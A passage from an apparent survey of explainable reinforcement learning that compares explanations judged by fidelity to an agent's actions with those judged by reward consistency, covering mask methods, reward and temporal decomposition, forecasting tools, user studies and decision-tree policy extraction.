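- They changed RL-in-RL to reward matching actions instead of matching rewards, and left the rest of the method alone. The yellow line became prominent again, so the cause was the principle of action matching, not the use of gradient descent.
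- They measured how far the agent's actions with masked images diverged from its usual actions over 500 steps. The divergence grew when they removed the yellow line and shrank when they added two more.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the yellow line is redundant, and in places call the attention to it fake. Their first experiment supports a narrower claim, that the agent can earn its usual return without the line. But their last experiment suggests that the line affects the agent's actions, and they propose that it helps locate the car precisely enough to reproduce the same action. If the policy uses the line for fine steering, a faithful account of its behaviour should name it, even though the steering corrections do not affect the reward. The line would then be like the robot's sign, which determines the turn without affecting the reward.

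A more direct test would be to erase only the yellow line from an image and see whether the steering angle changes. The divergence scores are less direct because removing the line changes the input to the mask network as well as to the agent. A mask network that had learned to rely on a yellow line might produce worse masks without one. That would explain why the divergence grew when the line was missing, but would less easily explain why the divergence shrank when there were more lines.

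The agent trained without a yellow line seems to provide the strongest evidence against action matching. Yang and colleagues consider it obvious that the line has nothing to do with this agent's decisions. But the agent had no reason to learn to ignore yellow lines, so a bright new stripe in the middle of the road could well affect its steering. Erasing the line would settle this case too.

Yang and colleagues also report a failure on a zigzag turn, which the agent had not seen in training. The mask highlighted the grass beside the road, and they infer that the agent was attending to the wrong thing. This is plausible, but the turn may have been just as unfamiliar to the mask network, so either the agent or the mask network could be the source of the error.

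### When the next reward reveals little

To show that RL-in-RL achieves its aim, Yang and colleagues give six examples from Duckietown in which the agent acted differently with the masked image but earned the same reward to four decimal places. In one example, the steering values were 0.59 and −0.40, so the car steered left in one case and right in the other, yet both actions earned a reward of 3.7743. The researchers take this as evidence that actions cannot fully represent the pursuit of reward.

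Alternatively, the next reward may hardly depend on the action. The reward includes a term for speed, yet in another example forward speeds of 0.92 and 0.66 both earned 3.1084. If the reward at each step depends mainly on where the car already is, almost any mask will pass a one-step test, and a bad turn will lower the reward only later.

The same problem arises in games where points are rare. Yang and colleagues counted how often the reward was anything other than zero.

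| Game | Steps per episode | Steps with a non-zero reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1,634 | 22 | 1.36% |
| Breakout | 1,357 | 59 | 4.37% |
| Space Invaders | 921 | 33 | 3.59% |

When no available action can change the next reward, every mask matches that reward perfectly. Only the sparsity term then distinguishes between masks, so the best mask is blank. Yang and colleagues nevertheless regard their results on these games as evidence that the method works when rewards are rare, because its heat maps highlight sensible things, such as the ball and paddle in Breakout.

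The heat maps may be sensible for other reasons. The mask network may generalise from the few steps at which the reward did depend on the action. Alternatively, the part of the network copied from the agent may respond most strongly to whatever the agent uses to choose its actions, in which case some of the apparent attention to reward is attention to action. Comparing these masks with those of a network trained without the agent's features would help distinguish the two explanations.

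Yang and colleagues also recommend the $K$-step version for rare rewards. In Pong, a non-zero reward arrives about once every 73 steps, so $K$ would have to be around that size for a typical comparison to include one. Their multi-step heat maps come from Duckietown, with $K = 10$, and highlight the same white lines as the one-step maps, but further ahead. With a large $K$, however, the agent has plenty of time to recover from one bad move, because it sees normally after the first step. Many different masks could then lead to the same return, even if they hide something that the agent relies on at every step.

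### Rewards that omit what matters

Reward matching requires an environment that can be reset to the same state to measure the reward for each of two actions. This is possible in a simulator but not with a car on a real road, and many agents no longer receive rewards once they are in use. Action matching needs only recorded states and access to the agent.

The method also inherits any fault in the reward function. Suppose the delivery robot's left-hand route passes a school, and the robot's owners would rather it kept away, but the reward doesn't reflect this. Both routes still give a reward of 10, so a reward-consistent explanation omits the sign, even though the sign leads the robot past the school. An explanation of the robot's actions would include the sign. Features that affect an agent's behaviour but not its reward may be the most important ones to someone checking whether it does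 anything undesirable.

An explanation based on reward has other uses. An engineer could use the Duckietown result to decide which road markings a city must keep in good repair for the car to drive well, since the right white line matters far more than the yellow one. Yang and colleagues describe the features their method finds as a kind of safety boundary, without which the agent would perform worse. They also concede that the features found by action matching help people predict what the agent will do, and they hope the two principles will complement each other. This position is more defensible than their claim that action matching cannot truly interpret an agent.

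### Work since 2023

Yang and colleagues published the journal version in February 2024, and no one seems to have replied to it directly. Saulières describes the method as focusing on the immediate reward and lists it among those that explain an agent's choice of action. That category fits the method awkwardly, because it was designed to ignore differences in action that do not affect the reward.

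Later researchers have continued to judge explanations by whether they match the agent's actions. Zuo and colleagues train a mask for each possible action. The agent should take its usual action when it sees the image through that action's mask, and tend to act differently when it sees the image through another. When the agent saw the image through the mask for its chosen action, it kept to that action in 98.7% of states in Enduro and 99.6% in Seaquest. They leave long-term goals and future rewards to later work.

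One of their training conditions is relevant to the yellow line. It requires that the agent have no preference between actions when shown only the hidden part of the image. RL-in-RL has no such condition. When several features carry the same information, its sparsity term favours keeping one and dropping the rest, even if the agent uses them all. A mask that reveals only the right white line may preserve the reward, but this does not show that the agent ignores the other lines.

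Zuo and colleagues also tested different replacements for hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, the agent kept its action in 97.8% of states when they used the background colour and 95.9% when they used black. They then measured how quickly the chosen action becomes likely as the highest-ranked pixels appear, and the score was 68% with the background colour and 52% with black. RL-in-RL darkens hidden pixels towards black, so its masks may also depend partly on the choice of black.

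*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) criticizes heat maps for ignoring the rewards an agent has received and the states it has passed through. Its method divides the reward into parts and learns a separate mask for each. In the game Gopher, for example, the parts are the rewards for hitting the gopher and for filling in its holes. Each mask must keep enough information to predict its own part of the reward, but as little as possible about the other parts.

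Their method does not need a second reinforcement learner because it trains a neural network to predict the reward. That network is differentiable, so prediction errors can adjust the masks directly. The method therefore tests whether the reward is predictable from what remains visible, rather than whether the agent would earn the same reward. A second version requires each mask to keep enough information for the action value $Q$, which includes later rewards. However, the masks develop while the agent is learning, so the method cannot explain an already trained agent.

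The mask for critical time steps that Cheng and colleagues developed in 2023 is the method most similar to RL-in-RL among those that deal with whole episodes. It also relies on a second reinforcement learner and a term that prevents a trivial solution. Cheng and colleagues found that training the masked agent to match the original agent's return directly may never settle, because it can overshoot each time it raises a return that is too low or lowers one that is too high. They derived a training objective that, in theory, never lets the gap between the two agents' average returns grow from one update to the next. But because the objective compares averages, a masked agent would match the original perfectly if it won some games the original would have lost and lost as many that the original would have won.

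## Explanations that forecast rewards, and how to check them

Anyone can check a forecast of rewards against the rewards the agent then receives. A forecast has to predict the amount of reward, whereas a mask that matches rewards only has to preserve it. An agent's action values already forecast its return, but a single number doesn't show where the return comes from or when it will arrive, so researchers have split the forecast by source and by time.

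### Splitting the return by source

Many reward functions are sums of parts with clear meanings. In Lunar Lander, for example, the agent gets a bonus for landing safely and penalties for crashing and for using fuel. The agent normally receives only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave it each part separately. If $R_c$ is the reward from part $c$, then

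$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi_c$ is the expected return from part $c$ alone. Shapley credits for predictions divide a forecast among the features of the state, whereas reward decomposition divides it among the sources of reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's two routes now differ, and its reward has five parts. The values could be as follows.

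| Part | Left | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 19 | 14 | +5 |
| Safety | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Smoothness | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Noise | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Battery use | −7 | −1 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | +3 |

The last column is a reward difference explanation. It compares two actions part by part, and here the left route is better overall despite using much more of the battery. Since a reward can have ten parts or more, Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the parts needed to justify the preference:

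1. Add up the disadvantages of the preferred action. For the left route they come to 7.
2. Take its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. Speed gives 5, and speed and safety together give 9, so these are the critical advantages.
3. Leave out the smaller of the two. Speed alone gives 5.
4. Take the disadvantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds what remains. Battery use, at 6, is enough.

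The robot prefers the left route because its advantages in speed and safety together outweigh its higher battery use. Speed alone would not be enough. The explanation leaves out smoothness and noise.

These explanations are only as good as the estimates of each part, and the estimates depend on what the learning algorithm assumes about the agent's next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three algorithms:

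- HRA, an older method for speeding up learning, assumes for each part that the agent will next take whichever action is best for that part.
- drSARSA uses the actions from training, some of which are random so that the agent explores.
- drQ assumes, for every part, that the agent will take the action with the highest total.

Only drQ's assumption fits an agent that always takes the action with the highest total value. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ's estimates converge to the correct value of each part for the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough.

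They tested the neural-network versions in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure that is small enough for exact calculation. During training, they computed the true value of each part for the agent's current policy and measured the average absolute error of the learned values. The error fell almost to zero for drQ and drSARSA but stayed large for HRA.

### Splitting the return over time

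Two actions with similar values can lead to very different sequences of rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly down past four coins worth 1 each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, going down has a value of 3.52 and going up 3.26.

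Temporal Reward Decomposition makes the agent's network output the expected discounted reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all later rewards. For a drone, the forecast is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 for going down and 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 for going up. A user can see that the drone goes down because the rewards arrive sooner.

Training compares the first number in the network's forecast with the reward received, and each later number with the forecast from the next state. Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce the right list, presumably because many lists have the same total.

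They retrained existing Atari agents in this way and checked whether the agents still played well. With forecasts of 25 steps, one set of retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. They also checked whether the forecasts added up to the original agent's action values, and found that they nearly did.

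Neither check tests whether the forecast gets the timing of rewards right, which is the purpose of the method. A forecast of 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.52 for the drone's downward route would have the correct total but be wrong about every coin. The forecasts also leave much of the return in the final number. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Towers and colleagues used for Atari, a reward 40 steps away keeps 67% of its value, so if rewards arrive steadily, two thirds of the return lies beyond a 40-step forecast.

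Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast events as well as rewards. Let $O^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the expected outcome $h$ steps after the agent takes action $a$. If the outcome is a reward between −1 and 1, then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, O^\pi_h(s,a) + c, \qquad |c| \le \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

where $c$ is the part of the value beyond the forecast's horizon $H$. If the outcome is an event, such as picking up a passenger, $O^\pi_h$ is the probability that it happens at step $h$. The method learns the expected total for every horizon up to $H$ and subtracts neighbouring totals to find the outcome at each step. It can learn from exploratory data, so it also works for actions that the agent would reject.

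Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a version of Taxi in which the taxi uses fuel and each move has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a likely pick-up at step 4 or 5 and a drop-off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger at step 18 or later. A user can see from these forecasts the fuel level at which the policy switches to refuelling first.

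The game is small enough to calculate the true probabilities, so Ruggeri and colleagues could measure the errors directly. They used the states from 10,000 episodes and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Event | Mean squared error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.000186 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.000103 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
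| Refuelling | 0.000045 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.000004 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.000246 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Move | 0.000491 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The mean errors are very small, about two percentage points even for moves, the worst case. But most of these events are unlikely at most steps, so always forecasting a probability of zero might also give a small mean error for a rare event. The largest errors are more worrying. Running out of fuel carries a 100-point penalty, so an error of 0.17 in its probability shifts the expected reward by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20 points for a completed trip. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that their explanations are reliable. That is true on average, but a user can't tell whether a particular forecast is one of the bad ones. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals in future work.

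### Forecasts for an existing controller

Reward decomposition and Temporal Reward Decomposition both require retraining the agent, which the operator of a working system may not want to do. In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) leave the agent unchanged and train a separate network to forecast each part of its return. They apply this method to two controllers. One picks the quality of a streamed video, and its reward depends on picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. The other sets the sending rate of an internet connection, and its reward depends on throughput, latency and lost data.

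Patel and colleagues replay recorded network conditions in a simulator and let the controller respond. In some runs they replace its first action with a different one, so that the forecasts also cover actions it would not take. They add up each part of the reward over the next five steps, which is long enough for an action to take effect in these systems, and train the network to predict the sums.

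In one example, the video controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another, although their recent histories were much the same. LIME highlighted the same features in both states, so it could not explain the difference. The forecasts explained it by predicting stalling at high quality in the first state but not in the second.

To measure accuracy, Patel and colleagues ran the controllers on recordings held out of training and took the squared difference between each forecast and the return that followed. They compared CrystalBox with two methods that estimate the return by simulating possible futures from the training recordings. CrystalBox had the lowest errors for all three parts of the reward, for both controllers, and for actions taken and not taken. The paper shows these errors only in graphs, without summary numbers. CrystalBox also produced a forecast in under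 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the simulations. Patel and colleagues call their measure fidelity, but it measures reward consistency, because it compares the forecast with rewards that the environment gave.

The results here also depend on the choice of recordings. The extended version of the paper, *CrystalBox* (2023), cites a Google study in which over 93% of YouTube streams never stalled. On a fast connection, the highest quality is always the best choice, so any method can forecast the result. When Patel and colleagues included all the recordings instead of only those with a risk of stalling or poor quality, CrystalBox still did best, but by a smaller margin.

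The researchers also used the forecasts to warn of trouble, for example when the forecast for stalling fell below −0.25. For the video controller's own actions, the simulation methods missed every long stall, while CrystalBox caught most of them with few false alarms. The simulation methods were better than CrystalBox at catching large drops in quality but gave more false alarms. For actions that the internet controller had not chosen, CrystalBox often warned of heavy data loss that did not occur.

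### Expected and realised reward

A single run can't show whether a forecast of expected reward is right when the reward varies by chance. Suppose one of the robot's routes gives a reward of 20 or 0 with equal chance. The expected reward is 10, so a forecast of 10 is correct, even though no run ever gives 10.

The average over many runs can. The reward has a standard deviation of 10, so over 100 runs the average has a standard error of

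$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{100}} = 1$$

If the forecast of 10 is right, the average will fall between about 8 and 12 in 95% of such tests. An average of 10.7 would fit that forecast and almost rule out a forecast of 15. Detecting a smaller error in the forecast takes more runs. With 400 runs, the standard error falls to 0.5, so forecasts of 10 and 11 are two standard errors apart.

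The same randomness affects squared errors. For a forecast $f$ of a return $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-f)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(G) + \big(\mathbb{E}[G]-f\big)^2$$

On the robot's risky route, the perfect forecast of 10 has an expected squared error of 100, and a forecast of 12 has 104. Almost all of this error comes from chance, which no forecaster could remove. CrystalBox's errors are good evidence that it forecasts better than the simulations, but because they also include error from chance, they do not show how far it is from the best possible forecast. Ruggeri and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their forecasts with exact probabilities.

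Errors can also cancel out in an average. In the robot's original task, a forecast of 9.4 for every trip would pass a test on the overall average, although it is too high for low-battery trips and too low for the others. A tester would find the error by averaging the two groups separately.

A correct expected reward doesn't show risk, since a forecast of 10 is correct both for a route that always gives 10 and for one that gives 20 half the time and otherwise nothing. A forecast of events can distinguish the two by including the 50% chance of 20. But separate probabilities for each step don't show how the rewards at different steps are related. Towers and colleagues show a forecast for Space Invaders in which one expected reward is spread over steps 23 and 24. If each step has a 0.5 chance of a reward of 1, the agent may be certain to get one reward at an uncertain time, or it may have two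 independent chances and get a total of 0, 1 or 2.

CrystalBox's extended version predicts the standard deviation of returns as well as the mean, and assumes that returns follow a bell curve. For the risky route, a bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation would give a 38% chance of a reward between 5 and 15, although the route never produces a reward in that range.

### Agents with wrong estimates

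Some forecasts fail because the agent's own estimates are wrong. In Cliffworld, the HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then moved right into a wall until the episode ended. It didn't move up because reaching the treasure would have ended the episode, while its values for every other action included gold as well as treasure. The agent estimated the gold as if it would go for the gold next, and the treasure as if it would go for the treasure next, but it went for neither.

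An explanation that reports these estimates is faithful because the agent used them to choose its action, but it is inconsistent with the agent's rewards because the agent never received the gold or the treasure.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found a subtler case in a simple strategy game. Their agent's values included large penalties for damaging its own side, even for actions that attacked an enemy. The agent had learned with a version of SARSA, so its values reflected its random attacks on friends during exploration. After training it stopped exploring and attacked friends only when it had no other option, but its values still included the penalties. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". They deliberately showed the agent's values without simplifying them, so the explanations were faithful to the agent even though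 its forecast was wrong.

Splitting the return into parts can make such mistakes easier to find. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed that HRA gave huge positive values to parts of the reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They could see this was wrong without any test runs, but the total alone would probably not have revealed it. They traced the error to the training algorithm, which produced small positive values early on and then amplified them.

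A network trained on outcomes, like CrystalBox, would forecast the rewards these agents actually get but would not show the mistaken estimates that led to their actions.

### Whether forecasts help people

Anderson and colleagues also tested whether their explanations helped 124 people with no training in AI. Participants tried to predict each of the agent's 14 decisions before seeing it. Afterwards, one group saw bars showing each part of the action values, another saw heat maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

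People who saw the reward bars gave better descriptions than those who did not, and the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with neither. Only eight people noticed the agent's paranoia, and all of them had seen the bars. But no group got better at predicting the agent's actions as the session went on. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants complained of too much information.

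Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. Many user studies only ask participants how well they understood an explanation or how confident they feel, and the answers can depend on who takes part and how the questions are worded. Gyevnar and Towers would keep such questions but add tasks with correct answers, such as predicting the agent's next action, finding a change to the state that would change that action, or identifying the agent's goal. Each task has drawbacks. For example, the next action can be easy to guess and reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps, and a goal test requires training several agents with different reward functions.

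Towers, Du and colleagues ran a test of the last kind with 100 participants in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth was penalised for every step it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly. Each question showed a game position with an explanation of one agent's decision, and participants chose that agent's goal from the four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 1,600 answers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

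| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | A video of the agent acting from a similar position | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | A chart of the next 40 expected rewards, with a summary in words | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A description of the action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

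The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, but gave about half as many correct answers with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. Confidence in individual answers was also misleading, as participants who felt very confident after reading the next action were right only 21% of the time.

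The forecast came second largely because of one goal. Towers (2025) reports the answers for each goal separately in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, which describes the study more fully. With the forecast, participants were right about half the time when the agent's goal was to lose a life. Only that agent had negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the sign alone. For the other three goals, 89 of 299 answers were right, or 30%, although the charts contained enough information to do better. Dots brought a reward every two or three steps, pills and ghosts brought one every 20 to 30 steps, and survival brought a constant 0.5. Towers suggests that most participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect these patterns with the goals.

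The written summaries may not have helped. Towers used the language model GPT-4o to write them and compared several ways of prompting it. In one example from Breakout, the chart showed an expected reward of 0.27 three steps ahead, which means a 27% chance of breaking a brick. Even when the prompt explained this, GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick, "with a high level of confidence". In another example, the forecast itself was wrong. It was 1.03, but the average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot exceed 1.

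The study has other limits. It had no attention checks, and some participants found the instructions confusing. Towers and colleagues had developed the two most successful explanations. The task also suits those explanations, which show what happens over many steps, while the other two describe only the next action. A heat map that fails to reveal a goal may still show correctly what the agent responded to. Success in the test also doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Participants could still have identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life from a forecast with the wrong size and timing for every reward, as long as the rewards were negative.

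## When fidelity and reward consistency conflict

Fidelity and reward consistency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. This can happen with two surrogates for the delivery robot, each a decision tree with a single test. The first checks only the battery, charging when it is below 0.3 and going left otherwise. The second checks only the sign and always follows it.

| Surrogate | Low battery (30% of trips) | Driving, sign left (35%) | Driving, sign right (35%) | Action agreement | Expected reward |
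|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge below 0.3, otherwise go left | agrees | agrees | disagrees | 65% | 9.4 |
| Always follow the sign | disagrees | agrees | agrees | 70% | 1.0 |

Action agreement, the share of states in which a surrogate picks the agent's action, is higher for the tree that follows the sign. Reward is higher for the tree that checks the battery, which earns the same as the robot on every trip. A tree with both questions would agree with the robot everywhere and also earn 9.4. The two measures conflict only because a tree with one question must leave out either the sign or the battery.

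### How small disagreements compound

If a surrogate picks the agent's action in every state that the agent can reach, it visits the same states and earns the same rewards, apart from chance. But a surrogate can also earn the same rewards with different actions. Nearly perfect agreement doesn't guarantee nearly equal returns, because a few different actions can lead the surrogate into states that the agent rarely visits, where the surrogate may keep making mistakes. This problem is called covariate shift.

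Suppose the delivery robot has to follow a painted line for 100 steps, with a penalty of 1 for every step off the line. The robot never leaves the line. A surrogate agrees with it in 99% of the states on the line, but after its first disagreement, the surrogate leaves the line and never returns. On average it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the line. If the trip is twice as long, the average penalty roughly triples, to 114.

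Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. Let $J$ be the total cost of a policy over $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If a surrogate $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the agent $\pi$ in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the agent visits, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) + T^2\epsilon$$

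The square appears because the surrogate has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. No better general limit is possible, since in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the length. Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. The program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item. When it has to use its own predictions instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

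The limit is much lower if the surrogate is accurate in the states it visits and the agent could recover from the surrogate's mistakes. Let $\epsilon$ now be the share of the states visited by the surrogate in which it disagrees with the agent, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over right after it. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. If the robot could always steer back to the line within two steps, $u$ would be about 2 and the extra cost over 100 steps would be at most about 2. If it could never get back, $u$ would be close to 100 and the limit would be no better than before.

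Ross and colleagues therefore proposed training a surrogate on the states it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), first trains a surrogate on recordings of the agent. It then runs the surrogate, records what the agent would do in each state the surrogate reaches, adds these examples to the data and trains again. This helps with both fidelity and reward consistency, because the surrogate learns the agent's actions in states where it would otherwise make mistakes.

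### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a version that gives more weight to states where a wrong action is expensive. Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. This is the agent in the first round and the latest tree after that.
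2. Label each state with the agent's action and add it to the data collected so far.
3. Draw a training set from these data, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Train a new tree on that set. After the last round, keep the best tree.

The weight of a state is the gap between the agent's expected return there and the return after the worst possible action:

$$w(s) = V^\pi(s) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

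For the delivery robot, a low-battery state has a weight of 8 − (−20) = 28. If charging gives a reward of 8 at any battery level, the worst action in a high-battery state is to charge, so the weight there is 10 − 8 = 2. Low-battery states make up 30% of trips but about 86% of VIPER's training set. If a tree has only one question, that question would then be about the battery.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an exact result. The return lost by taking the surrogate's action in state $s$ is $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s, \hat\pi(s))$, and the sum of these losses over the surrogate's own episodes equals the difference between its return and the agent's. The robot's sign-following surrogate loses 28 on 30% of trips, or 8.4 on average, which is the difference between 9.4 and 1.0. The surrogate that always goes left loses nothing. VIPER's weights are a cautious version of this measure, because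 they treat every disagreement as if the surrogate had chosen the worst action. The surrogate that always goes left therefore still gets a penalty of 2 when it takes the wrong turn, although that turn doesn't reduce its return.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a family of tasks in which the surrogate that agrees with the agent more often earns less reward. The agent earns $T$ over an episode of about $T$ steps. One surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share of steps proportional to $1/T$, yet earns nothing. Another disagrees in the same share of steps whatever the episode length, and its reward falls short of the agent's by a constant less than 1. The first surrogate's lead in action agreement grows as episodes get longer.

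VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's in the experiments. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, they earned perfect scores in Cart Pole, in a toy version of Pong and in Atari Pong with positions and speeds as inputs. The researchers intended to use the trees in place of the agent. A tree is much easier to check mathematically than a neural network. When the researchers checked the toy Pong tree, they found a case in which it would lose, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer.

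Later tests cast doubt on how much the weights help. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) points out that VIPER's perfect score in Cart Pole came from an easier version with 200 steps. In the 500-step version, trees up to eight levels deep scored 480 with VIPER and 476 with a method similar to DAgger. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but do not perform as well as trees of their size could.

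### Adding fidelity back in StarCraft II

*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* argues that VIPER's training favours reward over fidelity. VIPER's loss is zero when the tree and the agent agree, and otherwise depends on how much the choice of action affects return. A small tree can't reproduce the whole policy, so it will disagree with the agent where this loses little return. The paper goes a little too far in claiming that VIPER does not model fidelity explicitly, since the loss counts disagreements. But disagreements have zero weight in states where every action has the same value. If the robot could not charge above 0.3, VIPER would drop every high-battery state from its training set, and the tree would never learn about the sign.

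The paper's own method, FIPE, scores a surrogate by its return minus a penalty for differing from the agent:

$$R^{\text{FIPE}} = U - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

Here $U$ is the discounted return and $\eta$ sets the importance of fidelity. After each round of training, FIPE compares the new surrogate with earlier ones in a short test and keeps up to ten of the best.

The researchers tested FIPE on three maps in StarCraft II, where the agent commands a squad of soldiers against a computer opponent. On a map that requires two weak units to work together against a strong one, VIPER's trees had matched the agent's actions only about 40% of the time. The table gives the results for battles with three and eight soldiers on each side, averaged over ten training runs. The last two rows show results for FIPE with other kinds of surrogate, a nearest-neighbour model that copies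 the agent's actions in similar recorded states and a support vector machine that draws boundaries between actions in feature space.

| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 soldiers | Win rate, 3 soldiers | Agreement, 8 soldiers | Win rate, 8 soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.228 |
| VIPER, tree | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.007 |
| FIPE, tree | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.791 | 0.240 |
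| FIPE, nearest neighbour | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.774 | 0.643 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.769 | 0.788 |

On the map with eight soldiers, agreement with the agent is almost useless for predicting whether a surrogate can do the task. Agreement ranges only from 0.765 to 0.791, while the win rate ranges from 0.007 to 0.788. The support vector machine agrees with the agent barely more often than VIPER's tree but wins more than a hundred times as often. FIPE's tree has the highest agreement but wins only 24% of its battles.

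Part of this spread comes from comparing different kinds of model. Among the three trees, the win rate ranges only from 0.007 to 0.240, and the trees rank in the same order as they do on agreement. But DAgger's tree and VIPER's tree differ by 0.002 in agreement and by 0.221 in win rate, so they must make different kinds of mistakes or make them in different places.

VIPER's lower fidelity does not bring a clear gain in reward, contrary to the claim that it sacrifices one for the other. With three soldiers, its agreement is well below DAgger's and its win rate is almost the same. With eight, it has the lowest agreement and by far the lowest win rate. According to the paper, VIPER discards many examples, so its trees generalise poorly to rare situations. Weighting examples by reward may therefore fail to preserve performance if it leaves too few to learn from.

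FIPE's fidelity term did not reduce the trees' reward. With three soldiers, FIPE's tree had an agreement 0.176 higher than DAgger's and an average reward of 18.5, compared with 17.0 for DAgger's. With eight soldiers, its agreement was 0.024 higher and its average reward was 12.9, compared with 11.8. If a surrogate is far from the agent in both agreement and reward, learning more of the agent's actions can improve both. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when the surrogate is too small to represent the extra detail, like the robot's tree with one question.

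The surrogates that won most battles are also harder to understand than a small decision tree. A nearest-neighbour model stores examples rather than rules, and a support vector machine with many inputs is hard to read as a description of tactics.

### Rules scored on both criteria in 2026

More recent work often reports both fidelity and return. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from agents whose actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint. Exact agreement means little for such actions, so they measured fidelity by the mean squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's. Their method, ORCAID, divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula in each. They compared it with ordinary decision trees and two older rule-learning methods, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine control tasks. Each cell below gives the mean squared error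 in thousandths, then the surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

| Surrogate | Hopper | Inverted Double Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 51 / 89% | 12 / 103% | 71 / 90% | 51 / 78% |
| Cubist | 46 / 86% | 12 / 69% | 64 / 88% | 42 / 85% |
| Decision tree | 56 / 17% | 42 / 5% | 102 / 39% | 72 / 47% |
| RuleFit | 77 / 85% | 43 / 7% | 100 / 79% | 81 / 46% |

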